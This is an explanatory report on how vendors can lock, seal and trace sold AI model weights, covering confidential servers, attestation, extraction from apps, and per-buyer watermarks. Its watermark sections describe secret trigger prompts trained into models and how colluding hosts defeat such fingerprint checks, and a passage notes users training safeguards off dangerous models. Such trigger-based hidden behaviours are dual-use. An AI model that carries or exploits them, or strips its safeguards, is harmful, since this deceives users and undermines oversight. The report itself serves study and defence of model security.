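A technical lock is meant to let a model run on the buyer's machine while hiding the weights from the buyer, so that the seller keeps some of the control Anthropic had over Mythos Preview.

Google does this with its Gemini models through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software in the customer's own building. The first customers included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

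### How a sealed server works

Gururaj (2026), in *How Model Owners Can Deploy Closed-Weight Models Without Fearing IP Theft*, argues that ordinary security protects the weights in storage but not while the model runs, when an administrator may be able to read them from memory. Gururaj's company, Fortanix, sells a system that uses a trusted execution environment to protect the weights while the model runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, explains that such a system typically also has encrypted memory and narrow channels for input and output, so that nothing else gets out.

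For the version of Gemini that stays connected to the internet, the customer buys a particular Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 graphics chips. According to Google Cloud, the customer gives Google the machine's identification numbers, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are software-defined computers whose memory the processor encrypts. The server's administrator can start and stop them but can't look inside.

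Next, remote attestation lets the vendor check what software the machine has loaded. The processor computes a short code from that software and signs it with a secret key that only a genuine chip has. Altering a single byte of the software changes the code. The vendor checks the signature and compares the code with the one it expects. If a customer had changed the software to save the weights to a drive, the codes would not match, and the vendor would withhold the decryption key.

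A dishonest customer might pass the check on a genuine machine and have the key sent to a different one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) credits Knauth and colleagues with a 2018 solution that ties the encrypted connection to the attested environment, so the vendor can confirm that the machine receiving the key is the one that passed.

The protected environment uses the key to decrypt the weights, then loads them into the memory of the graphics chips. Those chips do most of the calculation and need their own protection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's product supports this. The slowdown seems small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the encrypted link between processor and graphics chip adds under 7% overhead for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Gururaj warns of significant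 slowdowns but gives no figures.

The seal also protects the customer when somebody else operates the server. Nvidia says the operators can't see prompts or fine-tuning data (IT-Online, *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI*, 2026).

The server must exchange a regular signal with Google for as long as it runs. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until contact returns. The limit is presumably meant to stop a customer from passing the check once and then taking the machine offline to work on it undisturbed. But an honest customer also loses access to the model if their internet connection fails for more than 30 minutes.

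### Servers that stay disconnected

Some banks and government agencies can't accept a constant connection to Google. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a second version for them that is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. Staff carry the software in on a portable drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

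In April 2026, Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced a smaller disconnected system that runs Google's Gemini on one Dell-made server with eight Nvidia chips. The server can be housed in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that the server holds the complete model.

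Without a regular signal, Google can't switch the server off remotely, so the protection has to be built into the machine. Driggers says the model is stored only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If the server detects tampering, it shuts down and records a marker that disables it until it is returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers get a new version of Gemini by briefly connecting the server over a private line. For customers who can never connect, Cirrascale wipes the old server and brings a new one.

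Google plans an arrangement between these two for European customers. Local partner companies operate its Google Cloud Dedicated service. According to 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* ("Google brings Gemini to its sovereign cloud, which can run for a year cut off"), the partner can run the service for 12 months without any contact with Google, and can block updates. Google has announced that Gemini will come to this service but has given no date. Only the operator, which Google chose, can run the service independently for that long, and ordinary customers still depend on the operator.

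### What the buyer gives up

| What the buyer can do | Plain weights file | Connected Gemini server | Cirrascale's disconnected server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Train the model further | Freely | Only as Google allows | Only as Google allows |
| Choose the hardware | Any machine with enough memory | One certified Dell configuration | The certified server |
| Run it without contact with the vendor | Indefinitely | For up to 30 minutes | Yes, except for updates |

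Each step in the lock restricts the buyer. The buyer can't inspect the weights because the memory is encrypted. Attestation accepts only software the vendor has approved, which rules out the buyer's own modifications. The buyer can't choose the hardware either, because Google certifies a single configuration, and Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* confirms that the product does not run on any other. The buyer is still responsible for buying and maintaining the machine.

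A buyer who can't inspect the weights can still learn a little of what inspection would show. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that trusted hardware run tests on the secret weights, such as how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, and certify the scores. The program that serves the model is open source, so the buyer can read it. It computes a short fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, and the buyer checks that this matches the fingerprint on the certificate. The buyer then knows that the model is the one that was tested, but learns nothing about abilities or flaws that the tests didn't cover.

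These products are hard to call sales of weights, because the buyer rents the model. Gemini on Dell servers is licensed per server, according to Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control*. Cirrascale charges by user, by token or by server, and even a customer who buys the hardware outright pays for Gemini as a managed service. Cirrascale promises on its website that the models run "fully within your control". That fairly describes the customer's data, which stays in the building, but the customer has almost no control over the model.

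A vendor could make a sealed machine much more like a purchase. The buyer would pay once, the machine would work offline for good, and a third party would hold a means of unlocking it in case the vendor went out of business. The owner could resell the machine with the model inside without adding a copy. But the vendor could not then withdraw its keys if somebody found a flaw in the lock.

### When the attacker owns the machine

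Trusted execution environments are designed to resist attackers who control a computer's software, such as a cloud company's own administrators. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that they are not designed to stop an attacker with physical access, so a vendor has to judge the machine's surroundings separately from the attestation. According to the survey, this is why chip makers and cloud operators offer confidential computing together, with the chip blocking software attacks and the operator guarding the building.

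In autumn 2025, university teams in the US and Europe showed that, with physical access to a server, they could defeat the current protections of both Intel and AMD processors. One team did it with equipment costing less than $1,000. The team obtained secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, which also undermined the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop such physical attacks.

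That reply is reasonable for a cloud service, where the customer trusts the operator to control physical access to the servers. It doesn't help a vendor whose customer keeps the server at home, because that customer has physical access. Forged attestation is especially serious because someone who can sign false evidence could persuade a vendor that an ordinary computer is a sealed one, receive the key, and save the weights as an unencrypted file. The vendor could stop sending keys to that type of processor, but this would cut off every honest customer who owned one and would not recover the copy.

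Google therefore relies on more than the processor. It knows where each machine is, its technician installs the connected version, and the tamper marker on Cirrascale's server would show a failed attempt. A bank returning a server with signs of tampering would have to explain them to a supplier it needs, but a hobbyist with a sealed box at home could say that it had broken and buy another. Gururaj, whose company has an interest in promoting the technology, concedes that determined attackers may find undiscovered weaknesses.

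### Models on phones and home computers

A server with eight data-centre chips costs far more than a household can afford, so a vendor selling to individuals has to protect the model on machines the buyers already own. App makers have tried to do this for years with small models that recognise faces or read identity cards.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found models in 1,468 apps, and 602 of those (41%) had no protection, so anyone who unpacked the app had the model. They then ran 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models on their own phones. They got the AI feature working in 29 and extracted models from 18 of those, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%. A lending app had encrypted each of its models and then the whole bundle, but it still had to decrypt the models to use them.

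The 29 apps were not a random sample, since the researchers favoured popular models and couldn't register for many of the Chinese banking and loan apps. Their tool was also deliberately simple. The result shows what a moderately skilled person could do in 2020, but doesn't give a rate for all apps.

The same study has the closest thing to evidence about buyers who share. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different app companies using the same licence, including one licence that appeared in the apps of 12 companies, and they considered illegal use very likely. They also found that one badly protected app could expose a supplier's model for all its customers. Companies such as SenseTime and Face++ sold ready-made models to many app developers at once, and the models that the researchers extracted from 18 apps were used in 347 apps in all.

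Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, which covered unlimited devices but left the supplier unable to count them. A licence that required each device to check in online cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices. The check lets the supplier count the devices using a licence, but it requires a connection that a buyer who wants independence would rather avoid.

Later research suggests that simple copying still works well and that elaborate methods often don't. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes DeMistify, a tool that automatically extracts models from mobile apps and got 82.73% of them to run. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) identified 1,883 models in 334 of the 2,907 iPhone apps it covered, despite the iPhone's better reputation for security.

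Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in the computer security survey *SoK*, were able to reproduce 8 of the 25 published attacks they list; 15 had no public code. They reproduced three of the four attacks that take a model directly from an app or its memory, but only two of the 14 that infer it from signals such as timing or power use. Some methods also did worse on real models than originally reported.

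In another survey, *SoK*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call theft of models from phones "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and software. They also describe existing defences as partial and say they reduce speed and convenience. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that about half of the proposed defences address model theft. They add that numerous studies have found ways around isolated hardware too.

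A vendor of language models should expect more determined attackers than these app makers had. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted were 20 megabytes or smaller, and each did one narrow job. A 17-gigabyte assistant would attract thousands of hobbyists, and only one of them would need to extract its weights.

### Weights that only work with a secret

Phones and home computers also have trusted execution environments, and a vendor can run a whole model inside one if the model is small enough. The MLCapsule system did this in 2021, keeping the user's data on the device and the vendor's weights out of the user's reach. Language models are too big for this because the protected area has little memory and runs slowly, so most of the calculation has to happen on the graphics chip, where the owner can see everything.

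Researchers have tried giving the graphics chip scrambled weights and keeping the key for unscrambling the results in the protected area. Much of a model's work is multiplying an input *X* by a table of weights *W*. The graphics chip instead multiplies *X* by a scrambled table *W*′, and the protected area converts the result, *XW*′, to *XW*. For example, if one column of weights is (2, 3) and its secret number is 5, the graphics chip receives (10, 15). For the input (1, 4), it returns 10 + 60 = 70, and the protected area divides by 5 to get 14, the correct answer (2 + 12).

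A copy of the scrambled file is useless on a friend's computer, so this would stop casual sharing. Whether it stops an expert depends on how well the scrambling hides the original weights. Adding a random number to each weight would hide them very well, but the protected area would then have to do a multiplication as large as the one the scheme was meant to move out of it, so practical schemes use lighter scrambling.

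*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that several published scrambling schemes share. It matters when a vendor has made its private model by fine-tuning a public one, as makers of small models often do. The researchers built substitutes that performed about as well as the protected models. They then designed stronger scrambling, which on average left the substitutes only as good as what an attacker could build from the model's answers alone. They don't claim it is secure in general, because they tested it only against their existing attack. The largest model they used had 1.5 billion weights, and they did not consider attacks on the trusted hardware.

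### Permission for every answer

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the lock into the weights, so that the model would need no special hardware. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download the model, but it would answer a prompt well only if the owner had approved it.

The user's computer would turn the prompt into a short code and send it to the owner, who would sign the code with a secret key and send it back. The model would take both the prompt and the signed code. If they matched, its answers would be nearly as good as the original model's, and otherwise they would be clearly worse. The owner would never need to see the prompt, and a code signed for one prompt would not work for another.

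The obvious lock, a program that checks for permission and then runs the model, fails because anyone who has the file can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues propose building the check into the model's own calculations, so that removing it would be as hard as training the model again. They prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation works for such models. This cryptographic technique hides how a program works without changing what it does, but it is currently far too slow for a useful language model.

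Cheng and colleagues expect a full solution to take years of research. Their working version, OML 1.0, uses hidden marks and financial penalties to catch and punish unauthorised use afterwards instead of blocking it in advance. Even the ideal version would require the owner's permission for every answer, making the buyer more dependent on the owner than a signal every half hour would. The owner could raise the price, refuse permission or go out of business, so the buyer would get the privacy of a local model but little of the control.

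### Weights built into a chip

A vendor could also make a chip with the weights fixed in its circuits. The Canadian start-up Taalas has done this with one of Meta's small Llama models, mainly to make it run fast. The buyer would have no file to copy, and reading the weights out of the circuits would take a well-equipped laboratory.

This lock would leave the buyer unusually independent. The chip would keep working without the vendor's permission, prompts would stay on the buyer's machine, and the buyer could resell the chip without creating a second copy.

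Designing and making a new chip takes months and costs millions of dollars, so the vendor would need many buyers. A general-purpose model might lose much of its value before the chip went on sale, and the vendor couldn't fix a fault without replacing the hardware. The approach seems best suited to small models for jobs that change slowly, such as transcribing speech or reading old handwriting.

### Copying a model through its answers

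Weights are in principle easier to protect than films, because a viewer can record a whole film as it plays, while a locked model outputs only its answers. Distillation, which trains another model on those answers, weakens this advantage more if an attacker needs fewer of them.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no lock of their kind can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. They also give a number of answers that is enough to build a good imitation:

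*N* ≥ *C*(*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*²

Here *d* measures how complicated the family of models is, *ε* is the average squared error the attacker will accept, *δ* is the chance of failure, and *C* is a constant. Halving the acceptable error requires up to four times as many answers. If *d* were 10 billion and *ε* were 0.1, the attacker would need about *C* trillion answers.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that owners use the result to limit how many answers they authorise, but it is a weak guide. It gives a number of answers that is enough to copy the model, but fewer might also be enough, so staying below that number doesn't guarantee safety. It also assumes that the attacker starts from nothing and wants to match the model on every kind of question. Real imitators start from a capable free model and may want only one skill, such as programming, which takes far fewer answers.

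At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3, a sealed server with eight chips can produce about 13,000 tokens a second, or 1.1 billion a day. Moonshot would charge nearly $17,000 for that many through its API, and would have a record of the customer's requests. The owner of a disconnected server pays mostly for electricity, and the vendor doesn't see the requests. A home computer producing 20 tokens a second would need almost two years to generate as many, although a narrow skill may not require nearly that many.

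The vendor can make the answers less useful for training by hiding the model's reasoning and showing only the conclusion. Nayan and colleagues also describe defences that detect suspicious questions and return misleading answers. These risk giving wrong answers to honest customers who ask unusual questions, and customers who have paid for a machine will not tolerate many wrong answers.

Distillation mainly threatens sales. A model trained on the original's answers is usually weaker, but it can be good enough to take customers away, and no lock on the weights prevents this kind of copying.

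A lock is more useful on a dangerous model because it stops users from training the safeguards away. Users may still find ways to trick the model, and the vendor can't correct the safeguards on a machine that never goes online. The protection also ends once somebody breaks the lock. A vendor protecting sales may need the lock to hold for a year, but on a dangerous model it would have to hold for as long as the model could do harm.

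## Marking each copy to find the buyer who leaked it

A vendor that can't stop buyers from copying the weights can still try to find out who leaked them. The vendor gives each buyer a copy with a slightly different watermark and records who received which, as Mistral apparently did with the model that leaked as Miqu. If a copy leaks, the vendor reads its watermark and looks up the buyer.

### How a vendor reads a mark

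The vendor can hide the mark in the weights. A crude version would change the last digits of some weights in a pattern unique to the buyer, but quantising the model rounds those digits away. Better marks spread small changes over many weights. The vendor needs the leaked file to read them, and can download it after a public leak.

A host that runs a leaked copy shows outsiders only the model's replies. To trace such a copy, the vendor trains the model to react unusually to secret prompts, for example by answering "Yes." whenever a prompt contains a certain odd string. The vendor then poses as an ordinary customer and sends those prompts to the host. If different copies react to different secret prompts, the pattern of reactions identifies the buyer.

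Training a separate model for each buyer would take too long. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* that two earlier methods would need 54 and 69 days to mark 100,000 copies of an image model. Their method trains a set of small add-ons once and combines them differently for each buyer, which cut the time to about an hour.

### A watermark for mixture-of-experts models

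*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, in which a part called the router selects the few experts that handle each token. In the paper's method, PPMoE, a secret trigger makes the router select an expert it would not normally use, and the expert selected encodes one symbol of the buyer's code.

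The standard code has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion (4^16) different codes. Each position has its own trigger, made of rare characters or an invented word such as "zephyrquartz", which the vendor puts at the start of a prompt. Each symbol at a given position has its own expert. Suppose experts 12, 31, 40 and 57 stand for the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the first position. If the first trigger leads the router to expert 40, the buyer's code begins with 2.

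The vendor trains 64 adapters (small sets of weight changes), one for each of the four symbols at each of the 16 positions, and leaves the router and the experts unchanged. The adapters alter the layers that process the text before it reaches the router, and each learns to act only when its own trigger appears. The vendor also trains random combinations of 16 adapters together so that they don't interfere with one another. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, they recovered only 25 of 50 codes in full.

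To make a copy, the vendor adds the 16 adapters that spell the buyer's code to the original weights:

buyer's weights = original weights + adapter for position 1 + … + adapter for position 16

The buyer gets an ordinary file that is no larger than the original and runs no slower. On two of the models, training all the adapters took 1.3 and 2.1 hours on one data-centre chip, and making each copy then took 0.6 and 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer.

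A vendor that has the leaked file can run the triggers and watch which experts the router picks. It can also subtract the original weights and calculate how much of each adapter is in the difference. In an unaltered copy, the adapters in the buyer's code scored above 0.9998 and the others about 0.0001. If the vendor has only a host's replies, it builds trial copies with different codes and finds the one that best predicts them. This method used 128 queries per copy and recovered 234 of 240 codes in full. No unmarked model tested positive.

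Given the files, Liu and colleagues identified every copy in trials with up to 10,000 buyers, on five models with between 7 and 31 billion weights. They call the loss of quality negligible, and the marked copies kept an average of 96.9% of the original accuracy in maths, programming, factual knowledge and reading. But the loss varied, with Google's Gemma 4 falling from 92.7% to 90.6% on school maths problems and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 45.7% to 38.3% on reading. Even two points may matter to a buyer paying for a small lead over free models.

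The mark survived quantisation to 4 bits. Even from the model's replies alone, the vendor could still read every symbol after two advanced quantisation methods and at least 84% of them after plain rounding. At 2 bits the router's choices became unreadable, but the model was also useless.

At least 98% of the symbols were still readable after 300 steps of further training, but this is a light test because someone adapting a model for their own use may train it for much longer.

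Deliberate removal damaged the mark more. When the researchers deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, the model worked almost as well as before, but the router's choices revealed only 69% to 77% of the symbols. The vendor still identified at least 90% of copies, because only 10,000 of the 4.3 billion possible codes were in use and the closest match was nearly always right. Deleting half of the experts cut the share identified to between 12% and 73%. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights still revealed every code, because the adapters remained in the file.

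The inventors ran all of these tests themselves and assumed that the vendor keeps the unmarked original secret. A vendor that built its product from a free model would find this harder, because buyers could compare the product with the free model. PPMoE also doesn't work on dense models, which have no router, and many models small enough for a home computer are dense.

### Two other schemes

Hot-Swap MarkBoard works on dense models, including image models. Each add-on comes in a marked and a clean version, and the vendor picks a combination for each buyer. With 28 add-ons, there are 2^28, or about 268 million, combinations. The vendor reads a copy's code by sending it 28 triggers and noting which ones produce the trained reaction.

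A buyer might try to delete the add-ons, so Zhang and colleagues add random numbers to the main weights and subtract the same numbers in the add-ons. The model then works only with both parts. When they removed the add-ons from a small language model, its score on a school science test fell from 71.5% to 26%, about the same as guessing.

Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, combine a mark with a lock. Each copy needs its own "passport", a set of numbers that special layers turn into scaling factors. With the right passport, a small image classifier nearly matched its original 95% accuracy, but with another buyer's passport it scored below 21%. To trace a leaked copy, the vendor tries each buyer's passport until one works. The lock can stop a thief who gets only the model, but a buyer who wants to share it can send the passport too.

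| | PPMoE | Hot-Swap MarkBoard | CHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Language model, 31 billion weights | Language model, 7 billion weights | Small image and graph classifiers |
| Copies told apart in tests | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Cost in quality | About 3% of accuracy on average | Under half a point | Almost none, but about a third slower |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | Survives | No result reported | No result reported |
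| Further training | At least 98% of symbols readable | Over 99% of digits readable | Over 95% of the signature readable |
| Deliberate removal | Weakens the router's choices, not the mark in the weights | Ruins the model before the mark | Ruins the model before the signature |

The signature that survived further training and removal in the CHIP tests is the same in every copy, so it proves that the vendor made the model but doesn't show who leaked it. Hot-Swap MarkBoard has no quantisation test, which is a serious gap because quantising is the first thing most people do with a large model.

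### Buyers who compare their copies

Two buyers can compare their copies to find where the marks differ. Suppose the vendor numbers its buyers in binary, so that buyer 5 has the mark 0101 and buyer 6 has 0110. The two marks differ only in the last two digits. By choosing those digits freely, the pair can produce 0111 and frame buyer 7.

Buyers can also average the weights of their copies. *DeepMarks* (2018), an early scheme for marking each user's copy, calculates that averaging *K* people's copies shrinks each person's mark to 1/*K* of its strength.

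Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes for this problem in the 1990s. They assumed that colluding buyers can change the mark only where their copies differ, because they can't find the other positions. Gábor Tardos later found much shorter codes. For each position, the vendor secretly picks a probability for the digit 1, perhaps 90% at one position and 5% at the next, and uses it to draw each buyer's digit at random. Wherever the colluders' digits agree, the pirated copy must have the same digit, so it matches their codes more often than an innocent buyer's. The vendor scores every buyer on the matches, giving more weight to rare digits, and accuses those with very high scores.

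The length of the code is given in ICS Theory Group's *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2007), a seminar notice that reprints the abstract of Tardos's paper:

length = O(*c*² log(*n*/*ε*))

*c* is the number of colluders, *n* the number of buyers and *ε* the chance of error. The *O* omits a constant factor, which was 100 in Tardos's original construction. For 10,000 buyers, five colluders and an error chance of 0.1%, the code needs 100 × 25 × ln(10,000,000), or about 40,000 digits. Boneh and Shaw's codes are about the square of Tardos's length. Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme* shortens Tardos's code by a factor of about four, which would leave 10,000 digits in this example. Ten times as many buyers would add only 14% to the length, but doubling the number of colluders would quadruple it.

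Some codes never accuse an innocent buyer, but according to *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, one of these handles only two colluders and another needs an impractically large set of symbols.

PPMoE generates its codes using Tardos's method, but each code has only 16 symbols with four possible values each, which hold as much information as 32 binary digits. It still identified all the colluders when five of 10,000 buyers averaged their copies. Averaging helps the vendor trace them, because an adapter that appears at two-fifths of its strength must have come from two of the five. A code with 12 positions and 16 possible symbols at each raised the limit to 20 colluders. Liu and colleagues also report tracing groups of up to 100, but only in trials with 100 buyers in total, so the largest group included everyone.

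They tested only plain averaging, but Tardos's guarantee covers anything colluders do at the positions where their copies differ. In preliminary experiments with smaller networks, *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) found that picking each weight at random from one of the copies had much the same effect as averaging. Zhang and colleagues tested only swapping add-ons between two copies, which ruined the model.

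Colluding hosts can also run several copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) counters this by giving each secret prompt to a random quarter or so of the buyers. With 2,048 prompts, any three buyers have about 29 in common, and their copies agree on those, so the hosts don't notice anything. An innocent buyer holds only about seven of the 29. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, this method identified a colluder almost every time.

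The number of prompts that guarantees success grows by a factor of nearly 800 between three colluders and five. Nasery and colleagues expect hosts to stay in small groups because running five copies costs five times as much as running one. That cost doesn't limit colluders who average their weights, since they end up with a single model.

A vendor could also make copies that become useless when buyers combine them. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) takes this approach for image generators, arguing that tracing codes identify colluders only after they have made a working model.

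### Hosts that hide the mark

Developers of secret-prompt marks have mostly tested them against innocent changes, such as further training. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten published methods against a host trying to avoid detection. The host had the weights and knew how each method worked, but didn't know the secret prompts. The vendor's checks failed every time with eight of the methods, and 94% and 65% of the time with the other two. The model remained useful to ordinary customers in every case. One of the eight methods came from *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, which has the same lead author.

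Broadly, the host succeeded by treating suspicious prompts or replies differently from normal ones. PPMoE and Hot-Swap MarkBoard weren't among the ten, but they seem vulnerable to the same approach, because PPMoE's triggers are strings that no normal customer would type and Hot-Swap MarkBoard trains language models to give one fixed reply. Neither team tested a host that screens its customers' prompts.

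Marks in the weights don't have this weakness, so a vendor is in a stronger position when the weights leak publicly than when a host keeps them private. In the second case, Liu and colleagues suggest using the model's replies as preliminary evidence and getting the weights through a court order or by buying a copy on the grey market.

### Whether tracing deters buyers

Film studios have marked advance copies for decades. Before the Oscars, they sent copies of new films, called screeners, to the thousands of Academy members who vote. In 2004 investigators traced films that had appeared online to screeners sent to the actor Carmine Caridi, who had passed them to an acquaintance. The Academy expelled Caridi, and a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. about $300,000.

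The studios knew every recipient by name, could sue them, and could damage their standing in the industry. Screeners still leaked in later years. In 2015 the mark on a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* pointed to a disc sent to a film executive, who said he had never seen the disc.

A vendor of weights would have the same problem, because a mark identifies the account, not the person who leaked the file. The leaker could be an employee, a relative or a burglar. An extra copy takes seconds to make, so the vendor could give a company a separately marked copy for each engineer. That would narrow the search, but it would also give an insider more copies to combine.

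The accused buyer can also blame the vendor. Whoever holds PPMoE's adapters can assemble any buyer's copy, so a dishonest employee could leak a copy with a buyer's mark in it. Before ordering a buyer to pay for the leak, a court might want proof that the vendor had kept the adapters secure.

Tracing can still strongly deter a buyer who uses their real name and has some savings. Suppose the vendor can read the mark in 90% of public leaks, the name on the account is genuine in 80% of those cases, and a court can reach half of the people named. A buyer who leaks then has a 36% chance of being sued successfully. If that costs them $40,000, the expected loss is $14,400. The mark would not deter someone who buys with a stolen card and a false name, or a foreign intelligence service.

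The vendor can't find copies that are shared privately, but a mark still makes private sharing riskier, because a leak by any friend leads back to the buyer. With the same invented figures, if each of four friends has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the buyer's expected loss is about $570. If the group of five from the pricing example shares that loss, each member bears about $113, and the limit price rises from $25 to about $167. The mark only has this effect on buyers who consider the small risk their friends create, and many won't.

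Buyers' uncertainty about being caught helps the vendor. *BlackCATT* (2026), a tracing scheme for models that several parties train together, keeps its deterrent effect under strong attacks because colluders can't reliably estimate their chance of detection. The same should apply to a buyer who has tried to remove a mark but can't check whether anything is left. A vendor could also falsely claim to mark copies, but two buyers could expose this by comparing their files and finding them identical.

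A mark helps the vendor only after a leak. If the harm is lost sales, the vendor can recover some money, refuse to sell to the buyer who leaked the model again and make other buyers more careful. None of that undoes the harm if the model is dangerous.
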